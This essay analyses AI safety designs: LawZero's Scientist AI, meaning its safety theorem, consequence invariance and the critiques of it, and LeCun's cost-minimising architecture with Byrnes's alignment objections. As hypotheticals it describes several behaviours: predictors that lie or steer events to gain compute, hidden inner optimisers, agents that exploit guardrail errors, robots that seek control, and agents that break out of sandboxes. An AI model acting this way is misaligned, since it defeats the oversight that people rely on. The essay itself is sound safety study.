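The paper specifies contextualization "solely at the level of requirements". This is a serious gap, because the Predictor may train only on contextualized data.

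Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in the paper but suggest some. Researchers could ask the Predictor the same question in the factual format and as a question about what people say, to see whether it distinguishes the two. They could also check that its answers stay consistent under translation and paraphrase. The March overview says that LawZero is proceeding incrementally and evaluating each component as it goes.

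LawZero's research page lists one experimental study, but it concerns existing language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at one sentence of a text, either by switching off part of that activity or by adding random noise to it. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have switched off activity in this way during training, so a model might be able to notice when it is being trained. The result gives some support to LawZero's worries about current models, but the study doesn't test the Predictor or the Explainer.

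Bengio has a related project listed by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The project uses generative flow networks to find hidden reasons behind what people say, which is close to what the Explainer does. These networks learn to sample many plausible candidates instead of searching for one best answer. The project also aims to produce a guardrail for agents.

LawZero has much more money than it did at the start. It began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In February 2026, the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In July, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components.

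The largest sum came in September, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 magazine article. They would first serve as guardrails on other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. Bengio hopes to build agents on the Predictor later.

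LawZero's eventual product is undecided. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), its vice-president Catherine Saine suggests that companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, could integrate LawZero's methods into their existing systems. A guardrail made that way might start from a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues think experiments with such a hybrid could provide evidence for their approach, but the Predictor they analyse is trained from scratch.

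## Scientist AI: the safety theorem and the objections to it

The safety theorem by Bengio and colleagues, which LawZero published in July 2026, puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They analyse a Predictor trained from scratch because the theorem starts from a network with random parameters. The theorem concerns one kind of danger, in which the Predictor develops its own goals and distorts its answers to pursue them.

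### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can make its own prediction come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. A trained system might learn to do this if its training rewarded correct predictions about events that its answers could influence.

Bengio thinks earlier proposals for question-answering AI had this flaw, because people assumed developers would use reinforcement learning to reward good predictions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that such a system could improve its long-run record by lying now to obtain more computing power, or by getting rid of people to make the world easier to predict.

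Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive. Training scores the Predictor against a fixed dataset, and nothing its answers cause after release affects its score. This rules out rewarding it even for preventing a disaster.

The rule also applies when developers choose between saved versions of the network. If they kept the version whose forecasts came true most often after release, they would favour versions that influence events. The rule allows them only to record what happened and add it, as ordinary evidence, to the dataset for a later training run. A company that kept the version its customers liked best would presumably break the rule too, and companies could find that hard to resist.

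The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the guardrail depends on them. Training can penalise it for misjudging the chance that an answer will cause a bank run, but cannot penalise it for causing one.

### Reshuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine a list of every possible history of the world, each with its prior probability. A reshuffling σ exchanges some of these histories for others, but it must leave the past unchanged and preserve all the prior probabilities. If someone will toss a fair coin next year, swapping heads and tails throughout the list is a reshuffling. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

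Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every reshuffling σ, where σ*y* is what the statement *y* turns into after the exchange. For the coin, this means giving heads and tails the same probability.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior, the Predictor's training target, has this property. A reshuffling preserves the prior by definition, and it doesn't change the training data because they lie in the past. But a Predictor that answers 50% to everything also has the property, so having it is not evidence of accuracy. A half-trained network will almost certainly lack it, because its errors will be lopsided. The theorem therefore places its formal requirement on the training process, in which a step from one Predictor to another must be exactly as likely as the corresponding step between their reshuffled versions.

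A toy world shows the kind of steering an invariant Predictor can't do. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor announces the probability that the next step will be to the right, and the actual probability becomes whatever it announced, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy wouldn't stop the Predictor from steering the marker.

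Left and right are mirror images in this world, so swapping them is a reshuffling. Let *b*(*z*) be the announced probability at position *z* minus one half. Invariance then requires

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

Suppose a Predictor is steering the marker towards +5. At −3 it has to push right, perhaps by announcing 70%. The equation then forces it to announce 30% at +3, which pushes the marker left, away from +5. So an invariant Predictor can't draw the marker to +5 from every position.

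However, zero is its own mirror image, so a Predictor that pushes right from every negative position and left from every positive one satisfies the equation and keeps bringing the marker back to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The equation also permits pushing the marker towards +5 when it is right of zero and towards −5 when it is left of zero. If both positions were harmful, invariance would give no protection.

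More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the positions form a ring, and the marker's starting point is chosen at random after the Predictor's release. Every rotation of the ring is then a reshuffling, so an invariant Predictor can't favour any position.

In the real world, an event such as "the Predictor's owner buys more computers" has no obvious mirror image with the same prior probability. Bengio and colleagues reply that some reshufflings always exist, because future random events can be rearranged at the finest level of detail. But a reshuffling might turn a simple event into an enormous list of coincidences that no query could express, leaving nothing to compare. They call this caveat critical but don't analyse it. They also concede that invariance is hard to test from outside, and that its exact relation to the informal rule about training signals is still open.

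### The bound

The designers choose a harmful event, such as the AI escaping from human oversight. They then compare a system that releases every answer the guardrail allows with one that never answers. A Predictor is dangerous if the log-odds of the event are higher under the first system than under the second by more than a chosen limit. Both probabilities come from the ideal posterior, so "dangerous" here means dangerous according to the available evidence.

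Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same training score. They define two quantities:

- *R*_shell describes Predictors as random initialisation produces them, before any training. It is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band.
- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band.

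At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The proof is short. Training can raise the dangerous fraction of a band to at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so an average over the bands can't exceed that either. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that this product is small.

They expect *R*_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. For this to happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio used Go to make the same point in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100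 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

They expect *C*_bad to be modest because training contains no signal that distinguishes dangerous Predictors from harmless ones with the same score. Training could still favour the dangerous ones if they happened to share a feature that the training algorithm responds to.

The following illustration uses invented numbers, not estimates by Bengio and colleagues. It sets *C*_bad at 1,000 and assumes the same dangerous fraction in every band.

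| What harm requires | *R*_shell | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 independent errors, each with probability one half | About 9.3 in 10 billion | About 9.3 in 10 million |
| 5 independent errors, each with probability one half | About 3 in 100 | About 31, so no information |
| 30 errors that all follow from one false belief, which 1 Predictor in 1,000 holds | 1 in 1,000 | 1, so no information |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless in the last two rows. The third row is the most worrying, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers. A Predictor that wrongly rates a chemical as harmless will probably repeat that mistake in every conversation about it. Bengio and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't assume independent errors, but the enormous exponents in their examples rely on that assumption.

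*C*_bad might also grow with the number of errors. Bengio and colleagues expect its logarithm to grow at most in proportion to that number. In the first row of the table, each additional error halves *R*_shell, so if each error also doubled *C*_bad, the bound would never improve.

Their more careful estimate treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible query. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and the harm depends on 10 of them. For a random direction, those 10 account for 1% of the total squared error on average, and the chance that they account for 10% or more is below 1 in 10³¹. That chance would be far smaller with a realistic number of queries. But errors in a real network don't point in random directions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the training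 score barely changes.

The appeal to random networks is also weak, because it relies on what typical ones do. In the interview, Bengio asks what evil can come from a randomly initialised network and answers "Not much", which is true of a typical one because it produces nonsense. But *R*_shell also covers the extremely rare random networks that score as well as a trained Predictor, and these may be just as capable. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need dangerous Predictors to be rare even among these networks, but the uselessness of ordinary random networks is no evidence of that.

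### What they prove and what they assume

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant and that the bound follows from its definitions, provided *C*_bad is finite. They argue informally that the two factors are small and say that nobody can compute either directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the chance of a dangerous Predictor "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. That is a conjecture about the conditions, since it isn't based on a calculated figure.

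The wider safety case also assumes, among other things, that the guardrail would be good enough if the Predictor were perfect. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If the limit for one answer is a rise of 1 in the log-odds of harm, ten answers could each add slightly less than 1 and together take the risk from one in a million to about 2%.

Another assumption is that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to make the posterior itself harmful. The relevant hazards must also be identifiable from the posterior.

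Readers who doubt the claims about *C*_bad can use a simpler result that needs neither *C*_bad nor *R*_shell. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the guarded system should then become as safe as one using the posterior. But this result only describes the end of an ideal training run, and it assumes that training gets there. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors before that point, which include every Predictor that will be used in practice.

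Bengio and colleagues also exclude several dangers from the theorem:

- People may misuse an honest Predictor.
- The Predictor may make honest, uncoordinated mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
- Attackers may write queries designed to fool it, or use prompt injection.
- Developers may build unsafe agents on top of it.
- Several Predictors may interact in ways that are unsafe even if each is safe alone.

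These exclusions are reasonable for a first theorem, but they include much of what could go wrong with a working product. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety architecture that would also include independent verification and operational controls.

### Predictions that change what they predict

When more than one forecast could prove accurate, as with the bank whose customers might panic, the rule against rewarding consequences doesn't determine which one to release. Bengio's example is an election in which voters trust an AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win.

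The Predictor handles this by answering a conditional question. The scaffold proposes releasing a number *q*, and the Predictor estimates the probability of the event if that happens. The forecast is consistent if

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)).

Here "do" marks the release as an outside action, which can change the Predictor's estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. Each such question has a single correct answer, even if several values of *q* satisfy the equation.

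Sometimes no forecast matches the probability that results from releasing it. Suppose drivers avoid a road bridge whenever the forecast probability of a traffic jam there is at least 50%. The real probability is 10% if they avoid the bridge and 90% if they don't. The closest forecast is 50%, which is wrong by 40 percentage points. The design allows the scaffold to release the forecast with the smallest error, though in this case it would do better to explain the problem or give no answer.

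The scaffold can also query the Predictor about a world in which the system releases nothing. Some older proposals for AI oracles similarly had the oracle predict events as if nobody would read its answer. For the bridge, that forecast is 90%. Predicting this way gives the oracle no reason to manipulate drivers, but the forecast is wrong for any driver who reads it.

This seems a good answer to the fear that the Predictor will secretly choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, because the scaffold makes the choice openly. But somebody still has to write the criteria for that choice, and in the election example that person could decide who wins. The scaffold should probably refuse to forecast such an election unless one result is clearly more dangerous.

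### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI may have information that its answers don't reveal. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarises their starting point, a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. If someone can tamper with the cameras, a correct prediction of the picture may not reveal what is happening.

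The county might have the same trouble with a model trained on strain gauge readings. The model could perfectly predict that a footbridge's gauge will show nothing unusual, because the gauge is stuck. The model might even represent a crack in the steel internally, but the engineer wouldn't know how to ask about it.

Scientist AI's separate format for factual statements is meant to let a user ask whether the steel is cracked, as distinct from whether an inspector reported a crack or the gauge will show one. If the Explainer produces a reassuring argument that doesn't support its conclusion, the Predictor's probabilities should be inconsistent, which training penalises.

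Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that this is enough for safety even though it doesn't fully solve ELK. He treats the Predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computing power, it may answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but it shouldn't be confident about a falsehood. The guardrail can then block an action whenever the answer is "unknown".

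Most questions about harm concern uncertain events, so Bengio rephrases them as claims about probability. Whether an action will cause a death may have no definite answer yet, but "the posterior probability of a death is below 1%" is already true or false because it is a mathematical claim about the data.

The weak point is the assumption that the words keep their meaning. When someone in the audience asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the hidden variables would drift. Suppose "the steel is cracked" came to mean "a competent inspector would say the steel is cracked". The two statements agree in nearly all the records, so the mistake would increase the training loss only slightly. They differ when inspectors are wrong, which is when people most need a superhuman Predictor.

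Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the true meaning because that meaning explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. Some data help separate truth from opinion, such as program outputs that nobody has checked by hand. In the interview, Bengio says training needs such verified facts because the Predictor learns from them how factual statements work. Whether it can apply what it learns from programs to bridges and psychology is an empirical question. If it can't, he expects it to have low confidence, which would be harmless. But a Predictor that had learned the inspector's meaning could be very confident.

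He also suggested testing for drift by comparing these meanings with those of an ordinary language model. That would detect gross errors but might miss this one, because ordinary models learn from what people say.

### Goals inside the network

A network trained only for accuracy might still contain a process that pursues a goal, which AI safety researchers call an inner optimiser. Such a process could give accurate answers in almost all cases, because accuracy keeps the training score high, and underestimate harm only when that would advance its goal.

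Bengio and colleagues argue that if a dangerous inner optimiser's strategy influenced the Explainer's arguments, people could find it there. To stay hidden, the optimiser would have to keep giving wrong answers to safety questions. Training penalises those errors, and the theorem covers the Predictor whatever causes them. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so a hidden process couldn't carry a plan from one question to the next.

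The penalty might be tiny if the errors affected a few thousand queries out of trillions, so the design requires training to give safety questions a guaranteed share of the weight. This should help as long as the training questions resemble the ones the guardrail will need.

But a single inner optimiser could cause all the necessary errors together, like the false belief in the third row of the table, without thousands of independent accidents. The theorem still holds, since *R*_shell counts Predictors of this kind, but the argument that *R*_shell is tiny becomes much weaker. A better argument would have to show that hidden optimisers are rare among networks that predict well, and nobody has shown that.

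### Accuracy and usefulness

Critics also worry that the restrictions would make the system less capable, because it can't learn by trial and error in the world and a fixed dataset goes out of date. Bengio answers that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Developers can retrain it as new records arrive, and the scaffold can search databases or run programs for it.

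The scaffold could also choose experiments. Researchers can calculate how much an experiment should reduce their uncertainty about which of two theories is correct, and a good Predictor would supply the probabilities for that calculation. The guardrail would reject experiments that might hurt people.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models of the same size, because it would learn causal explanations that still work when circumstances change. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, reasoning that AI companies would be investing more in the method if it were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. These explanations are plausible, but they aren't evidence that Scientist AI would perform well.

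A more mundane risk is that the system will be safe but not very useful. In subjects with few verified facts, it may give probabilities close to 50%, and a cautious guardrail will often block an action when it can't rule out harm. Bengio regards this as the right way to fail, but customers may respond by switching the guardrail off.

### The critics on LessWrong

Two critiques on the forum LessWrong address earlier versions of the work. One objection in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, which concerns the 2025 proposal, is that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The 2026 Predictor only returns probabilities for statements, so it can't propose a plan itself. But the Explainer or a user could propose building the agent, and the Predictor might correctly assign a high probability to the plan working. The guardrail would then have to detect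 the danger and withhold the answer.

The same critique argues that an AI can't learn what causes what without acting, because many causal explanations can fit the same correlations. But scientific records already include plenty of actions, such as clinical trials in which researchers gave a drug to randomly chosen patients. A commenter added that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. The original poster replied that a system relying on such records would only index human knowledge. That seems too harsh, since the system could still draw new conclusions from old experiments. Some questions, though, will need new experiments, which a person or an agent has to carry out.

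A third objection was that nobody has constructed a formal language that describes all of reality. The 2026 design avoids this by using natural language, but that introduces the problem of drifting meanings.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a theorem published by Bengio and others in 2025. The theorem's guardrail uses the highest probability of harm given by any sufficiently plausible theory. The true probability of harm is very unlikely to exceed this value, as long as the true theory is among those the system considers. The paper points out that checking this condition for an AI with open-ended uses means checking that its world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem.

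The 2026 bound doesn't need that condition because it measures danger by the posterior, but this doesn't really answer the criticism. If every theory the system can consider omits a particular hazard, the posterior will omit it too, and a Predictor that causes that harm will still count as safe.

The critique's other point, which applies to both versions, is that a theorem about training can't prevent someone from adding a scaffold that turns the Predictor into an agent. This is easy to do, because the scaffold only has to query the Predictor for the probability that each possible action will achieve a goal, then take the action with the highest probability.

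Bengio now plans to build agents in roughly this way. He recognises that an agent trained separately from the guardrail could learn to find its mistakes, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. If a guardrail wrongly approves 1 harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries a million harmful actions will get about 100 through. He would therefore train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail is unsure. He calls a completely adversarial contest "hopeless", because no guardrail will be perfect.

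LawZero's first product is meant to guard agents that other companies have trained. Because LawZero won't control their training, these agents could learn to exploit the guardrail's errors, and the theorem gives no protection against that. The agents may not be trying to defeat it, though, and an honest guardrail would still be better than one with goals of its own.

### Testing the assumptions

Bengio and colleagues describe a test of the claim about *R*_shell. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them into bands by training score, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it. If none of 10,000 Predictors drawn at random from a band were dangerous, the researchers could be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of the band was dangerous. With *C*_bad at 1,000,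 the bound would still be 30%. They also couldn't draw random, untrained networks from the bands that matter most, because almost none score that well.

Another test concerning *C*_bad would use a harmless stand-in for danger, such as underestimating the risk of one fictional chemical. Researchers would check whether anything the training algorithm responds to predicts which of several similarly scoring Predictors have this fault. If so, training could be favouring the faulty ones by accident.

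LawZero also wants to train Scientist AI models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also test whether deception falls as the cheaper hybrids, which start from existing models, are trained further with the Scientist AI objective, though these hybrids lack the mathematical guarantee. Any loss of ability is hard to measure because LawZero has found that most openly available models score worse on benchmarks after even a little extra training of any kind. Bengio suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

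The random walk would also make a good small experiment. One group of Predictors would learn only from old records, and another would also receive rewards for accurate forecasts after release. The rewarded group should learn to announce 25% or 75%, because the marker's steps are then easier to predict than at 50%. The group trained only on records should show no such preference. If it did, its training would be rewarding influence in some way, which researchers could identify because the toy world is so simple.

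## LeCun's architecture of perception, world model, cost and actor

Yann LeCun's idea of safe AI is nearly the opposite of Bengio's predictor without goals. LeCun wants a machine that perceives, plans and acts on its own. Most of its safety would come from one component, which scores how bad each possible future would be.

LeCun described the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while he was at Meta. The paper is mainly about how machines might learn as efficiently as animals do, and it contains very little about safety. He has since made much stronger safety claims for the design.

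### The components

A warehouse robot built on LeCun's architecture might have to carry a box to a loading bay. Its perception module turns camera images into an estimate of the current state of the world, stored as a long list of numbers. The world model predicts how that state would change if the robot took certain actions. The cost module gives each predicted state a score, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort, and the actor searches for the actions that lead to the lowest total score. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator adjusts the other components for each task, for example by tuning perception to pick out boxes.

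One of the cost module's two parts is the intrinsic cost, which designers write and which never learns. LeCun wants it fixed so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. For a robot, it might penalise collisions, overheating and a low battery, and LeCun suggests adding terms for curiosity and something like empathy.

The other part is the critic, a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. A robot that is far from its charger may have enough battery for now, but the critic can learn that trouble usually follows. It trains on the short-term memory, taking an old state *s*_τ and predicting the intrinsic cost (IC) recorded some time δ later. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared error

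(IC(*s*_τ₊δ) − TC(*s*_τ))²,

where TC, for "trainable cost", is the critic's estimate. Some of the stored states are ones that the world model only imagined, so the critic can pick up the world model's mistakes.

| Component | What trains it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Learning to represent video so that the future is predictable | The estimated state, to the actor, world model and cost module |
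| World model | Predicting what comes next, in video and after the robot's own actions | Predicted states, to the cost module |
| Intrinsic cost | None: designers write it | The immediate cost of a state |
| Critic | Records of the intrinsic costs that followed earlier states | An estimate of future cost |
| Actor | None when it searches for a plan; its fast policy learns to copy the plans it finds | Proposed actions, to the world model; chosen actions, to the motors |
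| Short-term memory | LeCun gives only an outline | Stored states and costs, to the critic and world model |
| Configurator | LeCun leaves this open | Settings, to the other components |

The boundaries between these components are fairly weak. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* assumes that all the modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in one module's output would affect the final cost. That makes planning easier, but LeCun also wants to use these calculations for learning. If developers used them to retrain the world model, it could learn to predict low-cost futures instead of accurate ones. The components also exchange lists of numbers that people can't read, unlike the written plans in Drexler's open agency.

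### Planning by minimising cost

To make a plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on. The world model predicts the resulting states one at a time,

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

and the cost module adds up their costs over *T* steps:

*F* = *C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*_T).

The cost of each state is a weighted sum of all the intrinsic terms and all the critic's terms:

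*C*(*s*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ TCⱼ(*s*).

The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*. The actor repeatedly adjusts the actions to reduce *F*. When the actor can't improve the plan, the robot carries out the first action, looks at the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model-predictive control, and versions of it are decades old. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns its world model and part of its cost.

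LeCun (2023) distinguishes a task objective, which measures how far the system is from its goal, from guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The following example, which uses invented numbers and does not involve the critic, shows what a guardrail does.

The robot is six metres from the loading bay and can move two metres per step. A worker stands in the aisle, four metres ahead. The task cost of each state is the distance left to travel, in metres. The guardrail adds 10 to the cost whenever the robot would be within a metre of a person.

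| Plan | Task cost after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total without guardrail | Total with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight down the aisle | 4 + 2 + 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Go round by the next aisle | 5 + 3 + 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay put | 6 + 6 + 6 | 18 | 18 |

The guardrail makes the robot go around the worker instead of driving straight at them. The main attraction of the design is that nobody had to retrain the robot or write a rule about the next aisle to get this behavior.

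But if a pallet blocks the next aisle, the robot has to choose between driving past the worker at a cost of 16 and staying put at a cost of 18, so it drives past the worker. The penalty would have to be more than 12 to make it wait. When a guardrail is one term in a sum, an urgent enough task can outweigh it. Designers can set the penalty very high or rule out such plans altogether, but they have to think of that beforehand.

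In this design, no separate module or person approves a plan before the actor carries it out. Even if every plan is bad, the actor carries out the one with the lowest cost, so it stops only if stopping has the lowest cost.

The configurator creates another weakness because it can change the weight of each intrinsic cost term, even though the terms themselves are fixed. If it cut the guardrail's weight to a fifth, the penalty would fall to 2, and driving straight would have a lower total cost than the detour (8 against 9). LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the machine's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control, but he would still let the configurator change the weights.

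The world model's predictions may also be uncertain. If it gives an 80% chance that the worker will step out of the way, the average cost of driving straight is 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8. This is less than the cost of the detour, although the robot will come too close one time in five. LeCun suggests that the planner could also take the variance of the cost into account. Here the variance is 16, so adding a tenth of it raises the cost of driving straight to 9.6, and the robot takes the detour.

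### Predicting without drawing the picture

LeCun thinks building a good world model may be the main obstacle to progress in AI. A model can't predict every pixel of a video, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the future instead.

Suppose *x* is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road and *y* is a video of the same car a few seconds later. One network, called an encoder, turns *x* into a representation *s*ₓ, and another turns *y* into *s*ᵧ. A predictor then tries to get from the first representation to the second, and the error is

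*D*(*s*ᵧ, Pred(*s*ₓ, *z*)),

where *D* measures the distance between the two. The variable *z* stands for whatever the past doesn't reveal, in this case whether the car turns left or right. The representations can include the car's position and speed and leave out the trees.

If both encoders produce the same numbers for every video, the predictions are always perfect but useless. LeCun therefore wants training to keep as much information as possible about *x* in *s*ₓ and about *y* in *s*ᵧ, make *s*ᵧ easy to predict from *s*ₓ, and put as little information as possible into *z*. One method, VICReg, requires each number in a representation to vary from one example to the next and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.

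LeCun proposes stacking several JEPAs to plan over longer periods. A lower level might predict the next few seconds of driving, while a higher one predicts only that the car will reach the station in about twenty minutes. The higher level sets conditions for the lower level to meet, so a plan to commute to work eventually becomes a series of muscle movements.

Leaving out detail could also cause a safety problem, because the cost module can only penalise what the representation contains. It is hard to predict whether a toddler is about to run into the aisle, and training might discard some of the relevant clues, as it would the details of leaves on a tree. LeCun suggests training the system to predict extra variables that matter for its tasks. Designers could use this to make sure the representation includes people, but they would also have to list everything else that matters.

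### Controllable by construction

In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun describes such systems as controllable and safe by design, rather than by fine-tuning. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) likewise calls for machines that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". He argues that fine-tuning only makes a language model less likely to produce something harmful, whereas an objective-driven system can only produce actions that minimise its objectives. If those objectives include guardrails, they affect every decision.

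This is an advantage because a guardrail can apply in a situation that never came up in training, as in the warehouse, and engineers know which part of the system to change if it fails.

However, the claim about minimising objectives applies only when the actor plans by search. Planning is slow, and the system can plan only one task at a time, so LeCun's paper also gives the actor a fast mode. In this mode, a policy network trained to copy the slow search's plans goes straight from the estimated state to an action, without using the world model or the cost module. The network will probably imitate the guardrail's effects in familiar situations, but nothing checks its choices against the guardrail in unfamiliar ones.

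Even in the slow mode, the actor minimises predicted cost. The outcome is safe only if the designers wrote the right objectives, the world model predicts correctly, and the critic estimates costs in the distant future well.

### Byrnes and the missing intrinsic cost

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write the right objectives. He says LeCun needs a solution for the intrinsic cost but offers only a few suggestions, some of which would make things worse. He doesn't claim that the architecture can't be safe.

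If people might refuse to recharge a robot, hunger (a low battery) gives it a reason to charm them or to get control of a charger. Avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity give it similar reasons to want control. Designers could remove these three drives, but Byrnes thinks a system may need curiosity to learn at all. Useful motives, such as wanting to design a better solar cell, also lead to instrumental subgoals.

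LeCun hopes to balance the selfish drives with social ones, such as enjoying people's company and disliking their pain. His paper doesn't explain how to program these, so Byrnes guesses that developers might pay people to watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby feels joy. The developers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

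Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, while they thank it for the next dose. The frozen network might give this the highest scores for joy, praise and company. He sees no strong reason to expect a robot to avoid everything of this kind, though he doesn't claim it would do exactly this. Freezing the network stops it from getting worse, but also preserves any mistakes it already makes.

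One reader objected that the intrinsic cost wouldn't receive raw video, since it works on the world model's representations. Byrnes accepted that this might help somewhat. But people would then have to rate lists of numbers they don't understand, and the meaning of those numbers may change as the world model learns. If the 400th number means "person nearby" this year and something else next year, a fixed guardrail that relies on it will stop working.

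Another commenter proposed updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up, perhaps with no major changes within any five years. Additional networks could translate its states into readable text. The translation idea seems worth trying, but few companies would accept a world model five years out of date. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests further changes to the architecture in reply to Byrnes.

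Byrnes does see one advantage in having separate modules. Even if the world model and the critic are both hard to interpret, engineers know where each one is, what it does and how it learns, which gives them more ways to intervene. If they could interpret the critic well enough, they might shape the machine's motives directly, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

### A planner that finds mistakes

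The heroin example depends on a flaw in the frozen network, and a planner can exploit such a flaw without any malice, like the search for profitable battery controllers on the island. In a milder example from Byrnes, a robot that likes watching films of happy people edits its own films and finds that certain strange textures sharply raise the network's score. The critic can be exploited in the same way, since it has to score plans unlike anything in its records.

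Suppose the actor compares 1,000 plans that each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated cost of about 6.8 on average. With a million plans, that figure falls to about 5.1. Because the plans are all equally good, the extra search only finds larger errors in the critic's estimates.

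Errors in the world model cause the same problem. If the model wrongly predicts that the worker will step aside, driving straight again gets a cost of 6 and the guardrail has no effect.

Replanning after every action provides some protection. The robot moves two metres, sees that the worker hasn't moved, and makes a new plan. This works well when mistakes show up quickly and the robot can still correct them. It doesn't help if the first step is irreversible, or if the intrinsic cost is wrong, because the robot will still favour the same bad outcome after the next observation.

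Designers could also penalise plans unlike anything the system has seen before. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but the obvious versions would stop the system from learning new things or doing research.

### LeCun's answers

LeCun has answered such worries in fairly general terms. In an article he co-wrote for *Scientific American*, he argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. That is a good reply to people who think clever machines will naturally want power, but it doesn't address Byrnes's example, in which the robot seeks control only because control helps it with other goals.

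LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with turbojets, and says nobody simply "solves" safety for a technology like that. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports a similar comparison with aeroplanes. LeCun has said he expects alignment to be manageable, but that any such claim is speculation until somebody has a design for human-level AI.

Gradual improvement is probably the right approach for warehouse robots. It works only if early failures are small enough to learn from and the machine does not resist repairs. Byrnes worries that researchers could work out how to build a very capable planner before they know what to put in its intrinsic cost. He would stop the rest of the research programme until somebody had solved that problem.

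In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called the recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He is surely right about the sandboxes. But if agents can do exactly what they were asked and still break into another company, that supports Byrnes's point that objectives are hard to write, and LeCun's design would rely on written objectives even more heavily.

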